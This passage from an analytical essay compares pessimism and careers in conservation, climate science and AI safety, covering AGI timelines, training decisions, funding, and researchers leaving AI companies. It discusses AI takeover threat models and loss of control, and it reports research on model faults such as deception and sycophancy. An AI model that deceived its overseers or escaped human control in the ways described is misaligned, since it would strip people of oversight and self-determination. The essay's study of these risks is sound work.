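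Malavasi's argument about grief is more original. He doubts some scholars' view that mourning environmental losses gives people the energy to act. One example of such mourning is the funeral people held in 2019 for Okjökull, the first glacier Iceland lost to climate change. The main psychological theories of grief are about bereavement, and in all of them the mourner eventually accepts that the loss is irreversible and adapts to life afterwards. This is healthy after a death, but someone who grieves for a forest that is still standing may accept its loss while there is time to prevent it.

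The theories do not quite support such a gloomy conclusion. Malavasi describes one in which mourners alternate between grieving and dealing with the changes in their lives, so a diver could mourn a dead reef and defend the living one beside it. The marine ecologist whom Finnerty and colleagues interviewed expected only death but kept protesting. Malavasi also acknowledges that experiments have not confirmed one of his main images, the frog that fails to notice slowly heating water.

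He also wants people to keep their fear and worry "alive as a driving force" instead of treating them as something to heal, though he says people need support and places to share these feelings. This advice is risky for a profession in which more than a quarter of survey respondents were already in moderate or severe distress.

Malavasi proposes a larger goal, which is to make conservation a "transformative discipline" that tackles the economic and political causes of biodiversity loss, with emergency work in a supporting role. This switch can make sense even for researchers who think they are less likely to change how a country farms than to save a frog species. For example, a project with a 20% chance of saving one species would save 0.2 species on average. A campaign with a 1% chance of changing farm policy would save 0.5 on average if the new policy protected 50 species.

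## Time horizons and the value of partial success

Some AI researchers think a catastrophe could come before a student starting a doctorate today finishes it. Climate scientists forecast warming to 2100, and species loss unfolds over decades, so newcomers to climate science or conservation biology can expect a full career. Their work can also still achieve something after the world has missed its targets, while AI safety work may not be able to after an AI takeover. Both differences limit what AI safety can learn from the older fields.

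### How soon

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, began his lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (*Driverless*, Wells, 2026). By a takeover he means AI systems pursuing goals with so much power that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if developers go as fast as they can. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published a few days later, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

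Forecasts like these can change quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that AI good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Less than three months earlier, even the forecaster among them who expected it soonest had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate.

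A broader panel expected a much longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as affordable AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all their non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, gave a median date of 2047.

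These forecasts differ partly because people were predicting different things, since AGI could arrive without taking over. The panel also answered before the evidence that led Lifland and colleagues to revise their forecasts, and it may have underestimated even near-term progress. It expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already put one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

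Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will adapt more slowly, which will limit how fast AI changes society. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials could still take years. If this view is right, someone who starts training now could have decades of useful work ahead in reforming institutions and preparing society for shocks.

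However, slow institutions delay only the harms that depend on institutions using AI. Christiano argues that people might be unable to control a superintelligent system even if developers had trained it entirely inside a data centre. A hospital that took ten years to adopt AI would not slow that system down. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI could gain decisive power before most organisations have adopted it.

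Most published comparisons of climate and AI risk agree that AI moves faster. *Analysis of key AI analogies* contrasts climate targets for 2100 with national AI strategies that typically look about ten years ahead, and *What AI governance can learn from climate* says there is less time to act on AI. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, written when ChatGPT was new, also expects AI to move faster, yet advises people in AI safety to "play a long game". It argues that climate campaigners succeeded by patiently building organisations, political relationships and public support.

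That advice depends on how much time there is. Governments held the first World Climate Conference in 1979 and adopted the Paris Agreement 36 years later. A movement with only three years could not repeat this, but it could still set up organisations before agreeing on every policy. It could also try to gain time, as people in the field are doing. Christiano, for example, hopes governments will slow AI development.

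### Whether to spend five years training

Suppose a student needs five years of training, and AI will make all further safety work useless after a fixed number of years. If she has 30 years, training takes a sixth of that time and leaves her 25 years in which to contribute. If she has only five, training takes all of that time and leaves her none in which to contribute.

If training makes each year of her work m times as productive, and there are T years left, it is worth doing when:

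m × (T − 5) > T, or T > 5m ÷ (m − 1)

Training that doubles a researcher's productivity is worthwhile if she has more than ten years, and training that triples it is worthwhile if she has more than seven and a half.

A researcher who doesn't know how long she has to contribute may still do better to train first. Suppose she gives equal odds to five years and 30, and five years of training would double her productivity. Without training, she can expect to contribute 17.5 years of work on average. With it, she can expect the equivalent of 25, because she would contribute nothing if she had five years but the equivalent of 50 years of work if she had 30. She should skip training only if she thinks the chance of the five-year horizon is above 80%.

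This assumes a year of work is equally valuable in either case, which may be wrong. If AI will arrive within five years, the next few years could include the decisions that matter most. With even odds, she should start work immediately if a year's work is worth more than four times as much under the short horizon as under the long one.

An adviser at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours made a similar calculation in early 2023. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* used forecasts from a site whose users gave a 9% chance that AGI already existed and a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029. Someone who delayed her career by six years would therefore keep 41 ÷ 91, or 45%, of its value. The delay would be worthwhile if it made her a bit more than twice as effective. The calculation understates the loss from waiting, since it assigns full value to a career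 that begins a month before AGI arrives.

The odds that a student starting five years of training now will finish in time depend heavily on whose estimate she uses. By the panel's figures, she has at least an 80% chance of finishing before AGI exists. If Christiano's 50% estimate applied to every three-year period, with the risk spread evenly, she would have about a 31% chance of finishing before a takeover. This comparison is rough, because his figure assumes that nobody slows down and he thinks much of the risk lies further out.

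Students can also do useful research during a doctorate. The 80,000 Hours adviser compares it to an entry-level research job and points out that some students publish useful work within two years. The adviser concludes that how well a particular doctorate suits someone matters more than AGI forecasts. A reader objected that if forecasts get shorter, fewer people should do doctorates overall. Both could be right, because a shorter forecast might change the decision only for people who were already undecided.

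Other writers weigh the same trade-off differently. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argues that doctorates are usually much better than the alternatives at training people to lead research, though not the best preparation for most roles. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* replies in effect that three to seven years is a long time if AGI might come soon. Both give students advice, but nobody seems to have measured whether forecasts of near-term AGI change what students choose.

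Short horizons favour people who can contribute soon. Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, told his colleague Qureshi in May 2026 that people could move into many AI safety roles within a couple of months, even without a background in AI. He suggested taking a short course, talking to possible employers and preparing a project to show them. He also said that not everyone should plan for the shortest timeline, since a new graduate, unlike a senior official, has little influence to use now.

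If AI safety recruits mainly from other careers, evidence from conservation students may be a poor guide. Swaisgood and Sheppard worried about students who hear discouraging things for years at university before choosing a profession. An experienced lawyer who moves into AI policy after a three-month course has much less time to absorb the field's mood beforehand. She also has a career to return to, so pessimism might be more likely to make her leave than to stop her from joining.

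### What a recruit adds when AI does some of the research

AI systems already do part of the research, which changes what a newcomer can contribute. Lifland and colleagues report METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Todd cites Anthropic's Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that AI research and development will be automated by the end of 2028.

At first, automation could make a recruit more useful. If AI does a share a of her work instantly and she spends all her time on the rest, her output rises by a factor of:

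1 ÷ (1 − a)

A worker produces twice as much when AI does half her work and ten times as much when it does 90%, but she adds nothing once AI does all of it. Todd expects a similar pattern in many jobs, with people becoming more productive until AI can do the whole job. A safety researcher's most productive years could therefore be the last few before full automation, which is another reason for her not to spend them in training.

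The formula assumes she can trust the AI's share of the work. In alignment research, she may have to check whether the system is misleading her, which could take up much of the time she saved. AI also seems better at some parts of research than others. When Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. People who can choose good questions and recognise bad answers may remain useful for longer than people who mainly run experiments.

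The prospect of automating safety research could also affect morale in a way the older fields did not experience. The glaciologist with the melting glacier could at least trust her own measurements. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will work out the solution themselves. A newcomer who believes this may doubt both that the field will succeed and that her own work will matter. Conservationists who were dissatisfied with their own contribution were more distressed, so having both doubts could be harder to bear than pessimism about the field alone.

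### When one failure is enough

According to *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, most harms from AI are a matter of degree, like those from warming. The article calls the temperature targets "rallying cries". More capable AI might produce more spam, unemployment and automated crime, with no obvious point at which these become catastrophic. The article makes one exception, for the point at which AI could escape human control. Since nobody knows where that point is, it cannot serve as a safety target.

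*Notes from the other existential risk* warns against imagining a single cliff edge. Climate campaigners had treated 1.5°C as one, so they had to explain that they hadn't lost when 2024 became the first full year above it. The writer suspects that AI will not become dangerous overnight either. *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, by contrast, describes both debates as centred on a point of no return, which is a tipping point in climate science and the moment when systems begin to improve themselves in AI.

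Even when a problem has thresholds, motivation depends on whether anything is left to protect after the first failure. The climate has many thresholds, at different temperatures, and some changes would take thousands of years after the world crossed one. Extinction is a threshold for each species, but conservationists who lose one frog species can still save another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the related point that an existential catastrophe would leave humanity no chance to learn from its mistake and build better safeguards.

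Suppose ten conservation teams each have a 50% chance of saving a different species. On average they will save five. A team that raises its own chance to 60% adds a tenth of a species to that average, however badly the others do.

Suppose ten AI companies each have a 50% chance of keeping control of their systems, and one loss of control is enough for a takeover. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is about 0.1%. A company that raises its chance to 60% increases this to about 0.12%. If the other nine companies each had a 99% chance, the same improvement would raise it by about nine percentage points.

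Pessimism about other people's work should therefore be more discouraging in AI safety than in conservation. But in practice, companies' chances of success depend on each other. A technique that works at one company may help all of them because they use similar methods, and a careful company might be able to contain another's mistake.

AI failure can also be partial. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones, and people may have more chances to interrupt harms that accumulate. Takeovers could differ in severity. Christiano thinks a takeover would be reasonably likely to kill many people, but he would still regard one that killed nobody as the end of human self-determination.

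Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient to AI's risks, which they call the most neglected part of managing them. *Notes from the other existential risk* compares climate adaptation to a similar proposal, by researchers at the AI governance organisation GovAI, for society to adapt to advanced AI. The GovAI researchers argue that controlling which systems people build becomes less practical as the number of developers grows. Better defences against AI-enabled crime would be useful even if alignment research failed to meet its main goal, but they would be much less useful after a takeover of the kind Christiano describes, because people could no longer overrule the systems in charge.

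### An illustrative success curve

A simple S-shaped curve shows how expected failure could reduce the value of one person's work on an all-or-nothing problem. Let x stand for the field's progress minus the difficulty of the problem. The chance of success is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

When x is very low, the field is so far from a solution that a little more progress barely helps. When x is very high, the field will probably succeed anyway. One person's work makes the most difference in between. If she adds a small amount d to x, the chance of success rises by about:

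d × p × (1 − p)

This is the same p(1 − p) that Atkinson used for motivation, but here it describes how much the work achieves. On this curve, a given amount of work always raises the odds of success by the same percentage. Suppose a research team raises them by 1%:

| Chance of success without the team | Increase in the chance of success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.09 percentage points |
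| 1% | 0.01 percentage points |

The team achieves about 25 times as much when the chance of success is 50% as when it is 1%. Christiano's estimate of about 50% is therefore close to the point where an extra person would matter most, at least over the next three years. *Is AI safety the new climate change?* quotes the physicist Max Tegmark as putting the chance of losing control above 90% if governments don't regulate AI. At exactly 90%, the team would achieve a little over a third of what it could at 50%.

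On a graded problem, a team's effect need not shrink as the outlook gets worse. If each tenth of a degree exposes 140 million people to dangerous heat, a team that prevents a thousandth of a degree protects 1.4 million. If harm rises steadily, this is true whether the world is heading for 2°C or 3°C. If each further tenth does more damage than the last, the team's work becomes more valuable as expected warming increases.

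Even a small effect can matter a great deal when the stakes are high. If a takeover would kill all eight billion people, reducing its probability by 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 lives on average. The curve gives someone who expects failure a reason to compare AI safety with other work, but it doesn't show that she should leave the field. It is unclear whether an average like this would keep her motivated for years.

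The curve is only an illustration, and nobody has measured one for AI safety. Real progress might come in jumps, with years of work adding little until someone finds the missing idea or an accident leads governments to act. A newcomer to a small field may also find important problems that nobody has started on, and could then add more to x than a newcomer to a crowded field. This might offset the low value of p(1 − p).

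A person's estimate of success also combines the field's progress with uncertainty about how hard the problem is. Someone might say 10% because she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the problem is manageable. If it is, she gives the field even odds of success, and if it isn't, she thinks success is impossible. The team in the table would then add 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.09. If she thinks the problem is either so easy that the field will certainly solve it or impossible, the team adds nothing.

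The curve also counts every takeover as the same failure. Postponing one by a year would give billions of people another year of life or freedom, but the curve would assign no value to the work that delayed it if the takeover eventually happened.

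## Funding, employers and visible progress

AI safety researchers who lose hope probably have better job offers than conservationists who do, and some of those offers come from companies building the systems they worry about. AI safety researchers can also measure some kinds of progress within a day, but not whether the field is getting closer to its main goal. For both reasons, pessimism could drive more people out of AI safety than it seems to have driven out of conservation.

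### People and money

AI safety is still a small field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that it had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025 (two half-time workers count as one), up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 did other work, such as policy. The field grew by 40% a year on these estimates, but some of that growth may come from a more thorough search, especially for non-technical work, where the estimate rose fivefold. The author also acknowledged to commenters that the count had missed some organisations, so it is too low.

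*Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki from EA Crux Project, cites an estimate by 80,000 Hours that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including researchers at universities and the large AI companies.

Climate science and conservation are larger fields than AI safety, though nobody seems to have counted the people in either one the same way. The IPCC had 3,771 nominees for its next assessment, more than three times the AI safety count, and most climate researchers are too junior or specialised to be nominated. The conservation survey on distress had 2,311 respondents, twice the AI safety count.

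The same number of departures would therefore do more damage in AI safety. If 50 people left a field of 1,100, it would lose nearly 5% of its workforce. The conservation survey could not rule out that a small number of pessimists had left the profession, and losing that many could be serious for a field as small as AI safety.

Conservation spending is about a tenth of what is needed to meet critical biodiversity targets, according to a 2018 estimate by Barbier and colleagues. Pienkowski and colleagues, who cite the estimate, suggest that this shortage may partly explain why so many conservation jobs are insecure, badly paid and short of equipment. If spending grew by 10% a year, it would take about 24 years to increase tenfold, and the need would probably grow in the meantime.

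Governments fund climate research through space agencies, weather services and universities, so it has no single budget. This dependence on governments leaves researchers exposed to political decisions such as the recent US job cuts.

Philanthropists, governments and AI companies fund AI safety, and a single funding decision can noticeably change the size of the field. In October 2026, Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that aims to build AI that is safe by design. If employing and equipping a researcher cost $500,000 a year, $200 million would pay for 80 people for five years, or 7% of the 2025 count. Growth in the number of AI safety researchers may therefore result from funders' decisions and be weak evidence of how hopeful the researchers are.

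Funders can also pay for AI agents to do research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, paid experienced researchers $150 an hour to propose ways of fixing faults in AI models. They gave the same task to AI agents, which cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for the experiments. No conservation funder has had this option, and it could make a discouraged researcher's departure matter less, at least for work that agents can do.

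### How a queue of applicants hides pessimism

Conservation's shortage of money makes it hard to tell whether pessimism deters recruits. An employer can fill no more posts than it has, and no more than it has suitable applicants:

posts filled = the smaller of posts and suitable applicants

Suppose conservation employers have 100 junior posts and 1,000 suitable applicants. If pessimism deters 40% of the applicants, 600 remain and employers can still fill every post. Suppose AI safety employers also have 100 posts but only 80 suitable applicants. The same pessimism would leave them with 48, so empty posts would rise from 20 to 52.

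As long as applicants outnumber posts, the share of applicants that a field can lose before any post goes empty is:

1 − posts ÷ suitable applicants

This is 90% in the conservation example. For the assistant conservation officer's post with 303 applications, it would be 99.7% if every applicant were suitable. Staffing figures would therefore look normal even if pessimism had put off most potential applicants.

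The large number of applicants for conservation jobs is thus poor evidence that AI safety could be equally gloomy without harm, because the harm depends on which posts are hard to fill. Programmes for beginners may have far more applicants than places while employers search for months for someone to lead a research team. In that case pessimism among students would do little immediate damage, but among experienced engineers and officials it would leave important posts empty.

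Scarcity also changes how much good a recruit does by joining. If an employer turns away 302 people, the person who gets the job adds only the difference between her work and the runner-up's, while someone who fills a post that would otherwise have stayed empty adds all of her work. Whether a pessimist's effort is worthwhile therefore depends on who would do the job if she didn't, as well as on the field's chances of success.

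### Working for the companies that build AI

Many AI safety researchers work for companies that build the systems they worry about. Climate science would be in a similar position if oil companies employed much of the profession. Conservation has a smaller-scale version of the problem. Pienkowski and colleagues note that rangers may live in the communities they police, which can strain their relations with friends and family. However, rangers' employers do not usually make money from poaching.

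Technical safety researchers can train models, run experiments and find out why a system misbehaves, and the same skills can help a company make its products more capable. A safety researcher who decides that failure is certain and moves to a team building more powerful models stops working on safety and also speeds up the development of the systems she feared, whereas a marine biologist who retrains as a nurse stops helping the reef but doesn't harm it.

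This strengthens the argument that doomism would mostly affect professionals with good alternatives. Few conservationists can expect a better job offer without retraining, but an AI safety researcher might get one from another team at the same company.

Good alternatives also make it hard to tell why people leave AI safety, because someone as hopeful as ever might leave for a better offer. Chen and colleagues paid $150 an hour, over seven times the $20 that, according to the survey Audubon described, would keep 95% of aspiring bird biologists in their field. This compares short consulting jobs for experienced people with wages for beginners, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the two fields have different problems.

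The link between effort-reward imbalance and distress in conservation probably applies less to well-paid company researchers than to people in AI safety who live on short grants. Company researchers may instead suffer from doubts about whether they should work there, which the conservation questionnaire did not cover.

### Whether pessimists should leave the companies

In an open letter published on 8 October, deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) called on employees who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced systems. He argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because that work sometimes conflicts with the aim of releasing the next model. He rejected the companies' argument that they must win the race against China or each other, and doubted that governments would regulate the companies in time.

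Bengio granted that company researchers have real reasons to stay, because they have far more information and resources than outsiders and can use them to improve things. He said he was not judging those who remain, and asked them to consider honestly whether they wanted to be part of the effort.

The letter is both a warning and an advertisement for LawZero, which Bengio founded. He wrote that it and similar organisations lack time "and people like you". He is much more hopeful about this work than about the companies, saying he has never been more confident that AI can remain under human control. Swaisgood's imaginary student left conservation for cancer research, but Bengio offers pessimistic safety researchers a way to give up on their employer and still work on the same problem.

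Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Bengio's letter. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains that he was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. He thinks humanity may not survive the transition to AI systems smarter than people. He wants much more preparation for it, and his new job lets him keep working towards that.

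BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon went further, deciding to leave the industry after he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Anthropic's staff records would show both Benton and Coxon as resignations. To measure persistence in AI safety, researchers would have to find out where people went and whether they still worked on safety there.

Coxon also told *Time*, in a passage Bengio quotes, that there was an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among those who stayed. He said colleagues had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought there was a decent chance that everything would spiral out of control.

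If Coxon is right, expecting failure can keep people in their jobs. Someone who thinks the race will go ahead whatever she does has little reason to leave a job where she can at least make one system safer. This resembles Malavasi's loop of resignation, in which people are too busy with emergencies to ask why they keep happening. Researchers who expect failure but stay would also not show up in staff turnover figures.

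But Coxon had just left the colleagues he was describing, and they might have given a different account. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that some of Anthropic's key employees openly agreed that the race could end in catastrophe. Employees who say this publicly while still working there do not sound entirely resigned to it.

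Bengio's history suggests that a job can also affect what a researcher expects. For years he minimised colleagues' warnings, and he now says he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. A survey of company researchers might therefore find that optimists stay longer, even if staying had made them optimistic. Conservationists love their work too, but high pay seldom gives them a reason to believe that it does no harm.

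Leaving might also put pressure on the companies. Critics of the proposed moratorium on climate research doubted that governments would miss reports they were already ignoring. AI companies depend on skilled staff, so withholding labour could give researchers more leverage than climate scientists had. But safety staff may have less leverage than the engineers who make models more capable, and a company that sees safety work as an obstacle might not mind losing them.

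The case for leaving also depends on who would take over the job. Suppose a researcher does 100 units of safety work a year inside a company and would do only 50 outside, where she has less access to the best models. If her replacement would do 80 units and the outside post would otherwise stay empty, the company would lose 20 units when she moved and the outside organization would gain 50. If nobody suitable would replace her, the company would lose 100 units for the same gain of 50 outside. Two equally pessimistic researchers could therefore reasonably make opposite choices, and you couldn't tell from either choice whether they had lost hope.

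### Counting what conservation has saved

Conservationists can check whether their work helps even when the world misses its targets. In *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?* (2021), Bolam and colleagues asked experts how likely particular species would have been to die out without conservation. They estimated that conservation prevented 28 to 48 bird and mammal extinctions from 1993 to 2020. Fifteen species died out, or probably did, in that period. By this estimate, about 2.9 to 4.2 times as many would have died out without conservation.

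The estimate depends on experts' judgement about something that did not happen, and the experts may be inclined to think conservation works. It also leaves out plants, insects and most other life. But the experts could at least compare each species with similar ones that received no help.

Trials of particular actions provide more direct evidence. *The positive impact of conservation action* (Langhammer et al., 2024) combined 186 studies that compared outcomes with and without conservation. In about two thirds of cases, the action improved biodiversity or at least slowed its decline. Failed projects may be less likely to be published, so the true success rate could be lower.

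In these trials, a population that is still shrinking can count as a success if it would have shrunk faster without help. This supports the modest kind of hope that Swaisgood recommended. The trials also suggest that conservationists can be right to be both satisfied with their own contribution and pessimistic about their country.

### Tracking the projected temperature

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reports each year on the progress of climate policy. It estimates how much the world will warm this century under two scenarios, one in which countries carry out their pledges and one in which they only continue their current policies. The 2024 and 2025 figures below are from *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), and the 2026 figures are from Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

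| UNEP report | If countries carry out their pledges | Under current policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| October 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

Small changes in these figures are hard to interpret. The projections fell by 0.3°C between 2024 and 2025, but 0.1°C of this came from a change in UNEP's methods. UNEP expected the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to cancel another 0.1°C, which left only 0.1°C of lasting improvement. By 2026 the figure for pledges was higher again.

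The longer-term trend is more encouraging. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* notes that before the Paris Agreement scientists thought warming could reach 5°C. Growth in emissions has also slowed, from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Emissions in 2025 were about the same as in 2024, and the figures are too uncertain to show whether they rose or fell. UNEP's own summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), adds that solar and wind power have repeatedly grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and reports evidence that climate policies reduce emissions.

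UNEP used to compare countries' pledges with a path that kept warming to about 1.5°C. Now that the world cannot avoid passing 1.5°C, it compares them with a path on which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and has roughly even odds of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. To follow the new path, countries would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but their pledges amount to cuts of only 11–15%.

The most ambitious version of the pledges leaves a gap of 16 billion tonnes of emissions in 2035 when measured against the new path, whereas the gap would have been 25 billion against the old one. The difference of 9 billion tonnes arose only because UNEP replaced a target that was out of reach with an easier one, but someone who compared the two headline figures might mistake it for progress by countries.

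Even with a reliable figure, climate scientists would learn little about the effect of their own work. A fall of 0.1°C could come from cheaper solar panels, a new law or a recession, and no glaciologist could identify her share of it, whereas a conservationist can count the birds on her island. Conservationists who were more satisfied with their contribution were less distressed. Climate scientists may find it harder to protect themselves in this way, unless they judge their work by its scientific quality.

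### Measuring progress in AI safety

AI safety has no measure like climate science's projected temperature. The closest is the estimated chance of a catastrophe, but experts' estimates vary widely and can change within months, as can forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. No one can count the takeovers that safety research has prevented, either. Bolam and colleagues could judge what would have happened to a rare bird because other birds had died out, but no AI takeover has occurred that researchers could use for comparison.

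Researchers can, however, measure particular faults in present models. Chen and colleagues studied ten, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with harmful requests that users have disguised. For each fault they used three to five tests and calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

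If a model gave honest answers in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined these shares across tests using the geometric mean, which for two tests is the square root of their product. A method that closed 50% of the gap on both tests would score 50%, while one that closed 90% on one and 10% on the other would score 30%. This rewarded methods that changed the model's behaviour generally.

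AI agents proposed methods, trained small models with them for about half an hour at a time, and used the scores to choose what to try next. Their best methods reduced all ten faults, and for each fault the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The researchers covered seven of the faults and had up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human method, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven because the agents could revise their methods after seeing the results, while the researchers could not. The agents also had roughly 150 attempts, which makes a lucky high score more likely.

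An AI safety researcher can get the sort of feedback in an afternoon that a reef biologist waits years for. But the quickest feedback comes from tasks that AI agents are already good at, so she may see the field progress without the satisfaction of having contributed.

### What the scores leave out

People still have to do the work that is hardest to score. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, points out that somebody must decide which measurements are worth improving, and that it is hard to devise a task that measures whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Chen and colleagues add that agents have nothing to work on when a fault is new or so rare that nobody has built a test for it, and that some faults may appear only after an AI system has been working for days, which makes each experiment slow.

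Experienced researchers often disagree about which of these harder projects to pursue. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked researchers to compare pairs of safety proposals. Benton worked on the study at Anthropic. The estimated agreement between experts was 77% for the 92 pairs in the final set, compared with 50% by chance. The best AI model agreed with the experts' choices 60% of the time.

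The 77% probably overstates how much experts agree about ordinary proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that people said they made with strong confidence. But a reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that people had only about ten minutes for each proposal. With a week to think, they might have agreed more often.

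Judgement is easier to assess when an experiment produces a score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems typical of AI development. The best model matched the experts using less than half as much computing power for experiments, although the margin of error was wide. Sherburn measured how well models designed experiments for a given problem, whereas Baig and colleagues asked which problems and approaches looked promising. A new safety researcher has to answer that second question, and her advisers may give her conflicting answers.

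Conservationists disagree about priorities too, as the debate over triage showed, but they can eventually find out whether a species survived. Safety researchers who back the wrong project may not discover the mistake until a much more powerful system exists, and evidence that a project worked may also come late. The conservation evidence on seeing one's own results is therefore less reassuring for AI safety, where many people may never see theirs.

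Success on present models is also uncertain evidence about future ones. Chen and colleagues found that their methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but the original models were small. In another test, they had one of Anthropic's models train an early version of a slightly more capable one. The trained model scored 65% on a safety audit, close to the 72% scored by the finished version, which had gone through the company's full alignment training. These results are encouraging, but the researchers did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they could not test a model capable of a takeover.

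Coral restorers in the Florida Keys found in 2023 that years of work can fail when conditions change. A safety technique that works on every model tested so far could likewise fail on a much more capable one. Good scores may not comfort researchers who know this, so they could remain deeply pessimistic despite improving results for longer than conservationists would.

Researchers may also focus too much on problems that are easy to measure. Jehn and colleagues suggested that IPCC authors concentrated on 1.5°C of warming because governments wanted to know about it. AI safety researchers have a similar incentive to work on faults that can be tested well, because they can show funders and employers an improvement. Readers could then learn little from their publications about which problems they consider most dangerous.

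The amount of research is a poor guide to morale in climate science, and automation makes it an even worse one in AI safety. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study proposed 1,601 methods, each with its own short paper, so AI safety's output could now grow rapidly even if many researchers lost hope and left.
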